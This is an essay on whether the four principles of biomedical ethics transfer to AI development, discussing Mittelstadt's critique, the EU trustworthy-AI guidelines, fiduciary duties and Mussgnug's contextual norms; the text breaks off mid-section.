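# Can the principles of biomedical ethics be transferred to AI and engineering?

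## The four principles of medical ethics and how they came to be used for AI

Biomedical ethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with medicine, health care and research on human beings. Since the late 1970s, much of its teaching and policy has relied on four principles that the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice. In their approach, called principlism, they reason from a few general principles rather than trying to derive every answer from one moral theory such as utilitarianism. When governments, companies and universities began to write ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence in the late 2010s, many produced lists that resembled the medical one, and some influential authors deliberately modelled theirs on it. Ethicists disagree about whether this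 borrowing works. Brent Mittelstadt, the best-known critic, argues that the principles depend on features of medicine that AI development lacks. Defenders reply that the principles belong to a morality everyone shares, that engineers can make them specific enough to use, or that they help build the professional culture whose absence the critics point out.

### How the principles work

Respect for autonomy concerns people's informed choices. *Health Care Ethics* (2025), a bioethics textbook chapter by the Compost Collective, uses the familiar case of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion. A doctor may argue with the patient, and some ethicists think she must, but if the patient understands the consequences and still refuses, respect for autonomy counts against giving the transfusion. Nonmaleficence is the duty not to harm. For example, a paediatrician should not prescribe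 a medicine that would cure a child's complaint but cause a worse one. Beneficence is the duty to do good, as a surgeon does when she operates on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die. Justice covers fair treatment and fair distribution, so a doctor may not let race or sex decide who gets care.

All four principles are prima facie, meaning each is binding unless it conflicts with a weightier obligation in a particular case. The idea comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971), who listed seven such duties, including justice, beneficence and non-maleficence but not respect for autonomy. Kant, by contrast, thought some duties had no exceptions, so that one may not lie even to a murderer asking where his intended victim is. Medicine could hardly work that way, because an exceptionless duty not to harm would forbid chemotherapy, which damages the body. Oncologists give it because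 the good they hope to do outweighs the damage. Even when it is outweighed, the duty not to harm is still the reason to choose the least toxic treatment that will work.

Balancing means judging which conflicting principle has more weight in a particular case. With chemotherapy this is fairly easy, because the harm and the benefit fall on the same person and the doctor can ask her what she wants. The Compost Collective also presents a much harder case, in which a 39-year-old man in Brussels with acute liver failure, no insurance and no income needs a transplant within 48 hours. A matching liver is available, but the operation and aftercare would cost over €150,000. That is the hospital's entire charity budget for the year, which would normally support dozens of uninsured patients. Beneficence towards him conflicts with justice towards them, and the four principles do not determine which should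 take priority.

Specification makes a general principle more definite by stating who must do what, to whom, when, where and how. For instance, "respect autonomy" becomes a rule that before treatment the doctor must tell the patient the benefits, risks and alternatives, and must obtain the patient's agreement. Beauchamp and Childress regard the abstractness of their principles as an advantage because a principle with little concrete content can be specified for many different situations. If they are right, an engineering team could in theory turn the principles into specific rules for its own work, as doctors did with consent.

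Beauchamp and Childress justify these four principles by arguing that they belong to the common morality, the "set of norms shared by all persons committed to morality", whatever their culture or occupation. On this account, the principles apply to patients the obligations that all people already have to one another, and doctors did not invent them for their own use. Postcolonial and feminist critics doubt this claim and regard the emphasis on individual choice as distinctly Western.

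### Where they came from

The principles took shape in response to abuses in research. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed the course of untreated syphilis in poor, rural black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. The investigators withheld effective treatment long after it was generally available, to avoid interrupting the study. The press exposed the study in 1972. Congress then passed the National Research Act, which became law on 12 July 1974 and created a national commission to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on human subjects.

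The commission had eleven members, among them physicians, lawyers and ethicists. They met for four days in February 1976 at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont Conference Center, deliberated monthly for nearly four years, and published their conclusions in *The Belmont Report* (1979). Earlier codes, starting with the Nuremberg code for judging those who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, consisted of rules. The commissioners said that rules can conflict, can be hard to interpret, and often fail to cover complicated situations. They wanted broader principles as a basis for writing, criticising and interpreting the rules.

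The commissioners chose three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. They attached a practical requirement to each, respectively informed consent, the assessment of risks and benefits, and the fair selection of subjects. They discussed Tuskegee under justice, because the investigators had placed the burden of research on disadvantaged men when the disease was by no means confined to them. The section on consent is a good example of specification. The commissioners split consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, listed what researchers should disclose, and then asked how much detail was enough. They thought it inadequate to disclose only what practitioners customarily tell their patients, since research happens where no common understanding exists yet. They suggested that researchers give enough information for a "reasonable volunteer", who knows that the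 procedure is not necessary for her care, to decide whether to take part.

The *Belmont Report* lists Beauchamp as the commission's staff member for philosophy, and the first edition of his book with Childress came out in the same year. The two sets of principles differ slightly. The commission's beneficence included "do not harm", which Beauchamp and Childress made a separate principle. Its respect for persons covered both respect for people's choices and protection for those who cannot choose, but the name "respect for autonomy" reflects only the first. Beauchamp and Childress also wrote about biomedicine as a whole, whereas the commissioners carefully separated research from ordinary medical practice because Congress had asked them about research.

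The commissioners also made a narrower claim by picking their principles from those "generally accepted in our cultural tradition" rather than those shared by all persons committed to morality. So the list already had two different justifications within medicine, one local and one universal, before anyone tried to use it for software.

### The move to AI

By 2018 people who wanted ethical guidance on AI had too many principles to choose from. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, tried to reduce the number. AI4People was a European project with a scientific committee of twelve experts under the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. The committee compared six documents:

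- the Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference of the Future of Life Institute
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI
- the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE
- a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission
- five principles from a committee of the UK House of Lords
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies, researchers and civil society groups

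Together these held 47 principles. The committee fitted all of them under the four medical headings and one new heading, explicability.

The four principles kept their names when they were applied to AI, but much of their meaning changed. Floridi and colleagues observe that in medicine, autonomy most often fails because a patient has lost the capacity to decide. People who use AI give up decisions willingly. The committee therefore interpreted autonomy as the power to choose which decisions to hand over and to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. Justice in medicine typically concerns the distribution of treatments and other resources. In the AI documents, it also covers correcting past discrimination and protecting social support systems such as health insurance. Beneficence came to include a good environment for future generations, and nonmaleficence came to cover privacy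 and arms races. The committee could not tell from the documents whether the duty not to harm fell on developers or on their machines.

Explicability combines intelligibility, which answers the question "how does it work?", with accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?". Floridi and colleagues arrived at it through a problem with the medical analogy. If AI is a treatment, people could be either the patients who receive it or the doctors who prescribe it, because a small fraction of humanity designs technologies that change the lives of nearly everyone else. The people affected need to be able to find out what a system does and who answers for it, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the developers have respected the other four principles. Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, describes explicability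 as a second-order principle for this reason, while other writers deny that it is a separate principle at all.

In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) model AI ethics on bioethics because they consider it the area of applied ethics closest to digital ethics "in dealing ecologically with new forms of agents, patients, and environments". "Patient" here has its philosophical sense of whoever or whatever an action affects. "Ecologically" goes back to Floridi's earlier work, in which, as Adams points out, he called for an ecological ethics of the information environment.

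The reasoning seems to be that both fields have to deal with things that existing ethics did not readily cover. In medicine, the ventilator and the artificial kidney prolonged many lives in the 1960s, but artificial life support also left some patients in a permanent vegetative state. *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics* (2022) recounts that such cases made it necessary to change the definition of death. Software that makes decisions about loans or parole is arguably just as new.

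Floridi and Cowls also rely on the result of the comparison itself. Four of the six documents contain all five principles, and the other two contain three and four, so the principles appear in 27 of 30 possible places. Floridi and Cowls say that the medical principles "adapt surprisingly well" to AI but "do not offer a perfect translation", because the documents often use similar terms for different things. This caution is missing from the 2018 paper, and it deserves more weight than they give it. Headings as broad as "justice" and "beneficence" can cover almost any decent aspiration, so fitting 47 principles under five of them is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. They also describe a resemblance in subject matter, which leaves open whether developers stand in the same relation to users as doctors do to patients. Mittelstadt's objection starts from that question.

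The list reached policy quickly. In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society, and asked it for ethics guidelines. AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) adopted the five principles from AI4People and credited Beauchamp and Childress in a footnote. The draft drew more than 500 comments. The European Commission published the final text, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), on 8 April.

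Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The final version has four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Beneficence is no longer a separate principle, although Floridi and Cowls still credit the group with all five, perhaps because the seven more concrete requirements that the group derived from the principles include "societal and environmental wellbeing". The group drew its principles from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law rather than from a common morality.

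These lists are similar partly because they have common origins. Floridi chaired AI4People and sat on the expert group, as he and Cowls disclose. The European Group on Ethics wrote one of the six documents that AI4People compared, and according to Smuha, the same document was the expert group's first theoretical input. The lists are therefore better evidence of influence than of independent agreement. Floridi and Cowls trace that influence onward to the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, which reached 42 countries. The preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to the expert group's seven requirements, and in *Seen but overlooked*, Giersberg (2026) starts from the five principles to ask how people who build AI for farms and veterinary clinics should take account of animals.

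### Four senses of transfer

AI principlism is the practice of guiding AI development and use by lists of general principles, many of them modelled on the medical four. To ask whether the principles "transfer" from medicine to AI is to ask at least four things:

- Content: does the list of principles itself suit AI?
- Method: can developers apply the list as doctors and ethics committees do, by specifying the principles and balancing them as prima facie obligations?
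- Justification: do the reasons for accepting the principles in medicine also hold for AI?
- Effect: do the principles influence what developers do, to the extent that they influence what doctors do?

Parts of the biomedical approach can transfer without the others, as they did in the European guidelines. The guidelines kept almost all of the content but based it on human rights law instead of the common morality, and the list seems no worse for it. It is more doubtful that the method transferred. The expert group wrote in its draft that there is "no set way to deal with such trade-offs" when principles conflict, and it advised developers to have an ethical expert at hand. This alone is not a flaw, since Beauchamp and Childress have no formula either, and the Belmont commissioners conceded that their principles would not always settle a dispute. But a doctor who has to balance two principles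 can draw on consent rules, an ethics committee and decades of argued cases, while a developer who has to weigh users' privacy against the prevention of harm has far less to go on.

Ethical principles can fail to influence decisions even when their content is unobjectionable. In a 2018 study described in *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics*, McNamara and colleagues compared two groups of software engineers and students, one of which had read the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing. They found no meaningful difference between the two groups' decisions.

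Principles can also influence practice without being philosophically justified. Suppose a regulator required every producer of hiring software to test it for racial bias, and fined those who did not. Developers would then come closer to acting as justice requires, even if none of them had heard of Beauchamp and Childress and no philosopher had shown that the principles belong to a common morality. Likewise, the fact that engineers ignore a code is not evidence that its principles are wrong, and proving that all moral people share the four principles would not make a software company act on them. Mittelstadt's objection chiefly concerns method and effect.

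## Mittelstadt's four differences between medicine and AI development

By late 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles or values for AI. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, asked whether such lists were likely to influence developers as the four principles have influenced doctors. Mittelstadt is a data ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute. He thought that the resemblance to medical ethics had lent the AI lists some early credibility, and that they might not live up to it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

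1. Principlism has considerably influenced medicine, though it has not been "an unqualified success" even there.
2. It owes that influence to four features of medicine: common aims and fiduciary duties, a professional history with established norms, proven methods of translating principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability.
3. AI development lacks these features, or has much less of them.
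4. So principles may not succeed in AI development to the extent that they have in medicine.

Mittelstadt also argues that lists of AI principles rely on words such as "fairness", which people interpret in conflicting ways, so two companies can sign the same list and disagree about what it requires. He concludes that it is too early to celebrate the consensus on these principles.

The conclusion about AI does not strictly follow from the four differences. The four features could explain why principles worked in medicine without being necessary for principles to work elsewhere, and a field without them might have substitutes. Mittelstadt considers two, companies' fear for their reputations and the consciences of individual developers, and finds both too weak. Because medicine is his only successful case, he also can't tell which of the four features mattered most, or whether medicine would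 have managed with three. These gaps weaken his argument less than they seem to, because he concludes only that principles *may* fall short. Other people had treated the medical precedent as a reason to expect AI principles to work, and he only has to show that the precedent is a poor guide.

### Common aims and fiduciary duties

Mittelstadt thinks that doctors and patients, at some basic level, share the aim of promoting the patient's well-being, even though they often disagree about treatment and doctors disagree among themselves about what health is. When an oncologist and her patient discuss another round of chemotherapy, both are trying to work out what would be best for the patient. On some accounts of medical ethics, doctors must also defend their patients' interests against the hospital's.

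The law reinforces this aim with a fiduciary duty, which requires a person to put someone else's interests before her own. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a paper on designing chatbots that would owe their users such loyalty, gives the usual reason for this duty. A physician has expertise that the patient lacks, so the patient has to rely on her and is vulnerable if she abuses her position. A fiduciary who breaches the duty may have to pay substantial penalties.

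Mittelstadt found no counterpart in AI development to the priority medicine gives patients. Private companies built most AI systems, often for use on people who were not their customers. Suppose a company writes software that sets insurance premiums. The company wants sales, the insurer wants to avoid bad risks, an applicant with a chronic illness wants a premium she can afford, and healthier policyholders would rather not subsidise her. All of them can sincerely endorse fairness, but none has the standing of a patient, whose interests come first unless someone can give a good reason to set them aside. According to Mittelstadt, the company and its employees owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders.

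As a result, he argues, ethical decision-making becomes competitive rather than cooperative. Each party has a reason to favour whichever interpretation of "fair" burdens it least, and the company that writes the software gets to choose. Users therefore cannot trust developers to consider users' interests when interpreting a principle. A company may behave well for fear of bad publicity, but only while the public is paying attention. Individual developers may resist, as Google employees did in 2018 over a Pentagon contract and a censored search engine for China. Mittelstadt found some hope in those protests but noted that employees who put the public before the company often suffer serious personal consequences.

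The lack of a common aim makes the method of biomedical ethics harder to transfer, because people can balance two principles together only if they are trying to answer the same question. It may also reduce the principles' effect, since a developer who has weighed everything carefully may still work for a manager who wants the product shipped. It does not change the content of the principles, because an insurance applicant has as much interest in fair treatment as any patient.

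### Professional history and norms

Medicine also has centuries of argument about what makes a good doctor. Mittelstadt mentions the Hippocratic Oath, the Declaration of Geneva (a modern pledge for physicians) and the Declaration of Helsinki, which covers research on human subjects. His best example is the American Medical Association's code. The first version, from 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of the doctor's duty to benefit patients and keep them from harm. Later versions gave more room to other duties, above all respect for autonomy, and the code now contains detailed opinions on many practices and technologies. Scandals often prompted such changes, in the AMA's code and elsewhere. Anyone who suspects a doctor of negligence therefore has a detailed standard to judge her by.

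AI developers had no such record. They came from many disciplines, with different habits and ideas about what their duties were and to whom. The law had generally not recognised software engineering, the nearest established field, as a profession with duties to the public, because it had neither licensing nor a clear "standard of care", the level of skill and caution that a court expects of a competent practitioner. The two large professional associations, the IEEE and the ACM, had codes of ethics, but Mittelstadt thought they were short and theoretical compared with the medical ones and gave little specific advice.

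Mittelstadt also gave reasons why developers would find it hard to catch up. A surgeon usually learns fairly soon how an operation went, while the people who configure a model for a bank may never hear about the applicants it turned down. Research he cites suggests that people behave less ethically when they are far from their victims. Large teams in several countries build these systems, often no single person fully understands one, and people can rarely trace a fault to one decision. All these conditions make it hard to notice the mistakes from which a profession develops its standards.

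If he is right, this too weakens the transfer of method, because a development team in 2019 had few old cases to consult.

However, Mittelstadt's own account of medicine's past makes its long history look less important. He writes that principlism arose to correct the "minimal and unsatisfactory professional morality" that its proponents blamed on the Hippocratic tradition. The AMA's code was 85 years old when the Tuskegee study began, and the study continued for forty years. The Belmont commissioners also rejected customary disclosure as a standard for consent. So establishing the principles meant overcoming some of the profession's norms as well as building on them. One could even argue that a young field has an advantage, since it has fewer bad customs to abandon.

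Mittelstadt could reply that the old tradition had at least persuaded doctors that they had obligations to their patients, and that it had left behind medical schools, boards and associations through which new principles could spread. That seems plausible, but it would mean that the institutions matter more than the tradition's long history, and a field can build institutions in much less time.

### Agreement on contested words

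The argument about language relies on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term "essentially contested concepts", which dates from the 1950s. These concepts have several conflicting meanings, each of which a reasonable person can sincerely hold, because the interpretation depends on wider political and philosophical beliefs. Mittelstadt counts fairness and dignity among them. In a talk given about a week after the paper appeared, which the University of Oxford released as a podcast, he said that if he asked the room who thought AI should treat people fairly, almost every hand would go up, but everyone might have something different in mind.

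For example, a bank may want software to decide on loans when one group of applicants has a lower average income than another. One manager thinks it fair to apply the same income threshold to everyone. Another thinks it fair to approve the two groups at similar rates, because past discrimination explains the income gap. Both accept the principle of justice, but the software cannot satisfy both. A statement that the bank is committed to fairness would hide the disagreement until somebody had to write the program.

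Mittelstadt says that, at best, the vagueness of such words lets people adapt them to local circumstances, which is also what Beauchamp and Childress like about abstract principles. At worst, it hides a real conflict, which developers then settle however they see fit. By the time of his talk there were more than a hundred lists of principles, and he worried about a market in which companies pick whichever principles suit them.

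Earlier the same year, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, had also compared AI ethics with bioethics and come to a similar view. They thought phrases like "the benefit of humanity" win wide agreement because they commit nobody to very much. They contrasted such phrases with some companies' promises not to develop technology for autonomous weapons. Such a promise is specific enough for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken it, but it is relevant to only one sector, and many people reject it. If the example is typical, people who write guidelines have to choose between a principle that nearly everyone will sign and one that tells people what to do.

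Medicine has the same problem, though. Whittlestone and colleagues took part of this point from two critics of principlism in medicine, K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, who objected in 1990 that the principle of justice does not specify what is just. The administrators of the Brussels hospital could all believe in justice and still disagree about whether to spend the whole charity budget on one liver transplant. Principles have remained useful in medicine despite such disagreements, so contested words alone do not make them useless.

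Mittelstadt thinks a profession with a rich history and ethical culture, such as medicine, is "best placed" to debate such conflicts, even when it can't resolve them. The argument about contested words therefore counts against AI in particular only when combined with the other differences. By itself, it is an argument against trusting any list of principles, including medicine's.

### Methods of translating principles into practice

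Mittelstadt says that doctors with difficult cases rarely deduce what to do from the principles of autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice. Much of the principles' influence on medicine is indirect. Hospital policies already take them into account, and clinicians mostly reason from precedents and more specific norms that use the principles' vocabulary. For example, a doctor who obtains consent before an operation follows a procedure that other people developed and that committees, professional societies and licensing bodies have tested and revised.

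This is perhaps the most useful observation in his paper, because many writers of AI guidelines seem to have had the imaginary doctor in mind. In a related criticism, *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics* finds that AI guidelines generally expect designers to apply general norms to single cases, and points out that bioethicists have criticised this conception of applied ethics in their own field.

AI developers did have some methods to choose from in 2019. In value-sensitive design, for instance, a team identifies the people a product will affect and the values at stake, and takes account of both during development. Mittelstadt had three complaints about methods of this kind:

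- Researchers had mostly tried them in universities, where people are more receptive to ethical concerns than they are in companies.
- The methods tell a team whom to consult and what to discuss, but they cannot put a particular value into a product, and they give little indication of how far the finished product reflects it.
- They cost money. A company has to consult the people affected, perhaps employ an ethicist, and spend time on disagreements, and it may drop all this when it conflicts with commercial aims.

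He adds that each step from a principle to a working rule needs its own justification, even when people agree on the principle. Putting principles into practice is still difficult. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on ethics for software engineers, cites studies in which practitioners were generally familiar with ethical principles but had trouble applying them.

Of the four differences, the lack of proven methods bears most directly on the transfer of method, but it is also where the comparison seems least fair. Medicine must have developed some of its methods after adopting the principles, because precedents that use the vocabulary of principlism cannot be older than principlism. Mittelstadt compares medicine forty years after the first edition of Beauchamp and Childress with AI development one year after AI4People. A critic writing in 1980 might have found that doctors, too,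 had no proven way to put the four principles into practice. AI may not follow the same path, but the absence of proven methods in 2019 was weak evidence about what developers would eventually be able to do.

### Legal and professional accountability

A patient can sue a negligent doctor for malpractice, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. Mittelstadt thinks such sanctions give doctors an outside reason to fulfil their duties to patients, oblige the profession to maintain a standard of care, and make self-regulation more credible, since doctors may lose their livelihood if their colleagues find them guilty of misconduct.

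Mittelstadt found little legal or professional accountability in AI development outside particular areas of law such as data protection. The IEEE and the ACM could expel a member who broke their codes, but software engineers in most countries needed no licence, so an expelled engineer could keep working. A company gained a reputation for responsibility by adopting a set of principles and risked nothing if it ignored them. On his reading of the research, codes of ethics change behaviour only where organisations build them into their culture and enforce them.

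He also thought that unenforced principles could do harm. If companies promise to regulate themselves, policymakers have a reason not to pass laws, and the public may receive what he calls "false assurances" that a system is ethical. An ineffective list would then be worse than no list, because without one the lack of rules would at least be obvious.

This difference almost entirely concerns effect. Writing nearly five years before the EU's AI Act, Mittelstadt doubted that the situation would change soon, because AI developers were not a single profession, any new law would have to fit the existing law of many sectors, and decades of proposals to license computing professionals had met with little success.

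### What he concludes and what others have taken him to say

Mittelstadt concludes that a principled approach to AI "may not enjoy success comparable" to that in medicine, and that shared principles "are not enough to guarantee" trustworthy or ethical AI. The second claim, which gave the paper its title, is hardly controversial. Whittlestone and colleagues had already pointed out that even the strongest advocates of principlism in bioethics accept that principles alone are not enough. The comparison with medicine is hard to test because Mittelstadt never says how to measure success. As evidence that principlism succeeded in medicine, he mentions its place in teaching, in codes and in the language of ethical debate. This shows that doctors have learned the principles, but it is weaker evidence that they treat patients better.

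Mittelstadt seems to take for granted that AI developers are obliged to respect users' interests in privacy and autonomy. He calls it unacceptable that users have to depend on a developer's conscience or a public outcry before anyone takes those interests seriously, which would be an odd thing to say if developers had no such obligation. He does not claim that the four principles are false or irrelevant outside medicine, and none of the four differences gives an AI company a reason to think that it may harm people.

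Mittelstadt's argument does not depend on the view that medical ethics comes from medicine itself, but that view would support a stronger objection. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) quotes the bioethicist Rosamond Rhodes, who holds that the distinctive obligations of physicians "derive from the role and function of medicine". If the four principles had the same source, their justification would not extend to developers, who do not have the role of physicians and would need some other reason to accept them.

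Later authors have sometimes attributed something like the stronger objection to Mittelstadt. Ferdman and Ratti (2024), in *What do we teach to engineering students*, cite him for the criticism that the principles "are specific to the biomedical context" and that importing them into AI ethics is therefore suspicious. They reply that the principles belong to the common morality and so apply to engineers too. Mittelstadt could accept that reply and keep all four of his differences. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises him as advocating that AI ethics "cannot be tackled in the same principled way" as medical ethics, but he had written only that principles may have less success. His own institute, the Oxford Internet Institute, may have encouraged such readings. Its press release, *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (2019), says he argues that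 a principled approach "may not be the best way" to develop and govern AI ethically, but later quotes him saying only that "a simple copy and paste" from medicine will not be enough.

Other authors describe Mittelstadt's argument more accurately. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) reports that the differences "may limit the effectiveness" of principles, but still recommends principlism as a useful approach to conflicts between them. Andes, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *A Rossian Method for Applying Principles in AI*, treat Mittelstadt's four differences as challenges of implementation. They keep all four medical principles, add explicability and accountability as separate ones, and propose weighing them as Ross weighed prima facie duties. Mussgnug (2024), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, cites Mittelstadt on the growing disappointment with what principles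 had achieved. Mussgnug goes further than Mittelstadt by objecting that AI has no single context of its own for which to write principles.

### His recommendations

Mittelstadt's advice also fits the more modest reading. He makes five recommendations:

- Initiatives should say how their principles will have an effect, and provide for binding accountability, ethical review, documentation of models and datasets, and independent audits.
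- Governments, companies and others should support "bottom-up" work, in which researchers study real commercial systems and build up precedents from them.
- Developers of high-risk AI should need a licence. Regulators could start with systems for the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police.
- AI ethics should deal with organisations and their business models as well as with the conduct of individual developers.
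- Everyone involved should treat ethics as a continuing process, in which disagreement is normal, rather than as a set of problems for engineers to solve.

Much of Mittelstadt's advice is about how to make principles work, and he does not ask anyone to abandon them. He lists questions for anyone who publishes a set of principles, including "What happens if I fail to follow it?" His most radical suggestion is probably the one about organisations, since a company can train its developers well in ethics and still sell a product that nobody should have built. In his talk, he regretted that the European Commission's expert group had removed the "red lines" it originally planned to draw around types of AI that nobody should develop in Europe.

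### Whether the difference in aims comes down to law

Mittelstadt anticipates an objection to his claim about common aims. Hospitals also have budgets, private companies develop many new therapies, and doctors feel commercial pressure. He answers that this similarity to AI development is superficial because strict regulation stops medical institutions from sacrificing patients to profit.

This answer weakens his argument more than he seems to notice. If hospitals need regulation to keep them on their patients' side, then common aims do not protect patients, or at least not by themselves. Legislatures could presumably regulate AI developers to protect users in the same way. The difference in aims would then be largely a difference in law, and medicine would have three advantages over AI development rather than four.

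The nature of fiduciary duties supports this suspicion. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* quotes the legal scholar Maxwell Mehlman, who defines them as duties the law imposes where one party "is in a position to take advantage of" the other. They exist because the parties' interests may diverge, as a doctor's and a patient's can. Mittelstadt puts common aims and fiduciary duties under one heading, but fiduciary duties require loyalty when a lack of common aims makes it hard. On this view, the mixed motives of AI companies are a reason to give them fiduciary duties.

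Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, goes further and argues that some developers already have such duties. A company that runs an AI companion or adviser controls how it behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Users cannot check whether the company is using this control in their interest, and over months of use they come to rely on the product. Lange says the duty arises because the company has also undertaken to act for the user, by designing a product that seems attentive and concerned. Fiduciary law typically treats such an undertaking as binding even where the terms of service deny it. The other conditions are not sufficient by themselves, since an employer also has a good deal of control over employees without being their fiduciary. If Lange is right, the makers of these products already owe their users loyalty, and the main thing missing is a court or regulator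 to enforce it. The difference in aims would then again become a difference in accountability.

But I would not reduce the one entirely to the other.

 

The law can require doctors to put the patient first because their work serves a particular patient. Software that advises on parole affects the prisoner, possible future victims and the public, and nobody can be loyal to all of them. A legislature can rank their interests or limit what the software may do, but it cannot give them a common aim. Lange's account does not resolve this problem, since it concerns what a developer owes to an individual user and leaves conflicts between users for later work. Medicine has the same problem when patients compete for a limited budget, as in the Brussels case, where the four principles gave the least guidance. So part of the difference in aims remains, though it is small for a tutoring assistant and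 large for parole software or insurance pricing.

Mittelstadt also concedes that "a principled approach could be deemed successful" if a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and data subjects emerged from AI ethics. His objection therefore depends on conditions he found in AI development in 2019, and new laws could address much of it, unlike an objection that the principles belong to medicine alone.

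The concession also means that principles could succeed in a way his four differences don't cover. Even if developers never learn to specify and balance the principles, these could still persuade legislators to act. Law and principles developed together in medicine too, where an act of Congress led to the *Belmont Report*. But some of the problems Mittelstadt describes would remain under any statute. Developers would still work far from the people their systems affect, and large teams would still find it hard to say whose decision had caused a particular harm.

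## The objection that AI is used in many fields, each with its own norms

Mittelstadt compares AI development and medicine as occupations, and mentions the variety of AI's uses mainly as an obstacle to regulating it. The philosopher Alexander Mussgnug thinks this variety makes the comparison itself misleading. Psychiatrists, journalists and development economists established norms for their own fields long before they used AI, and Mussgnug argues that people who build AI for one of these fields are answerable to its norms from the start. The developers of a psychiatric chatbot should therefore look first to the norms of psychiatry. On this view, AI guidelines rest on the mistaken assumption that AI is a field that needs its own set of principles.

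### Contextual integrity

Mussgnug builds on the work of the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who wanted to explain why people object to some uses of their personal information and not to others. A patient who tells her doctor that she is depressed will usually accept that he may tell a specialist, but she would be appalled if he told her employer. Both disclosures reveal the same fact about her, so a simple division between private and public information cannot explain her reaction. Nissenbaum argues that each social context has norms about who may pass what information to whom, and on what conditions. Nissenbaum (2007) offers this as a framework for evaluating transfers of personal information, not as a full definition of privacy.

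A new practice that breaks such norms is a prima facie violation of contextual integrity. Prégent (2025) explains in *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology* that the practice may still be acceptable if it serves the purposes of the context, which in health care include curing illness and relieving suffering. A hospital that moves its records to a shared database lets more people see them, but it might reply that emergency doctors can now treat unconscious patients sooner. Nissenbaum would put the burden of proof on the hospital because she thinks established norms often preserve the lessons of long experience.

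This reasoning does not seem to depend on anything specific to privacy. O'Neill (2022), in *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change*, had already extended it to the full range of human values. Mussgnug applies it to contextual norms in general, in which he includes a field's best practices, methods, standards of evidence and virtues as well as its rules about information. If psychiatrists have learned from past mistakes how to keep patients' secrets, they have presumably also learned something about diagnosis.

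### Mental health chatbots and estimates of poverty

Mental health care has many contextual norms, including privacy law, the codes of professional associations, and manuals that classify disorders. Companies have introduced chatbots and promised help comparable to a therapist's, while therapists are expensive and scarce. Many of these companies then shared what users told the chatbots, for instance with advertisers, in a way that no therapist would be allowed to. Mussgnug cites the Mozilla Foundation, which in a 2022 report called the industry's practices a "data harvesting bonanza". Even Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit that counsels people by text message, shared user data with a for-profit spin-off that made customer service software.

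Mussgnug's other complaint about these products concerns diagnosis. Psychiatrists rule out alternative conditions one by one before settling on a diagnosis, and they consider whether the label itself might do harm. Mussgnug thinks that software working from statistical correlations lacks the awareness of a patient's situation that this requires. This argument depends on what the software can do, and current chatbots can at least ask follow-up questions. His point about self-diagnosis is stronger. Some people now come to a psychiatrist already convinced of what they have, and want only confirmation and medication. This makes a proper diagnosis harder, however good the chatbot was.

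The second case comes from international development, where researchers train models on satellite images and mobile phone data to estimate poverty cheaply and in great detail. Economists who measure poverty by traditional methods know that who counts as poor is partly a moral question, so they are expected to justify their choice of measure, check it and state its limits. According to Mussgnug, machine learning researchers commonly take an existing measure as given and train a model to predict it, without checking the measure or testing how robust the estimates are. He cites studies in which such predictions missed short-term changes and underestimated extreme poverty. When a family loses its harvest, for example, its roof may look the same in satellite images as it did before. An agency that distributes aid by these estimates may send money to the wrong villages, and people in the villages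 that get nothing cannot find out why or contest the decision.

Both cases support the claim that developers ignore contextual norms and that this does harm. It is less clear that these norms already bind developers, as Mussgnug says. He complains that nobody enforces HIPAA, the main American law on the privacy of health records, against mental health AI. But HIPAA applies to health care providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, and it often doesn't cover a company that sells an app directly to the public. The law bases the duty on a role, as Rosamond Rhodes does with the special duties of physicians. Mussgnug needs the duty to depend on the activity, so that anyone who offers therapy owes confidentiality. That seems right ethically, especially when a company advertises its product as an alternative to a therapist, but the company's lawyers could deny that it has this duty.

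### The scalpel and the new moral territory

Philosophers had a similar dispute about computers. In 1985 James Moor defended computer ethics as a distinct field of inquiry, and others later debated whether computing required a new moral theory or the old ones were enough. Donald Gotterbarn objected in 1991 that people were calling almost any wrong that involved a computer a matter of computer ethics. By that standard, he wrote, "my use of a scalpel to rob someone is a problem of medical ethics", even though the robber breaks the norm against robbery whatever tool he uses.

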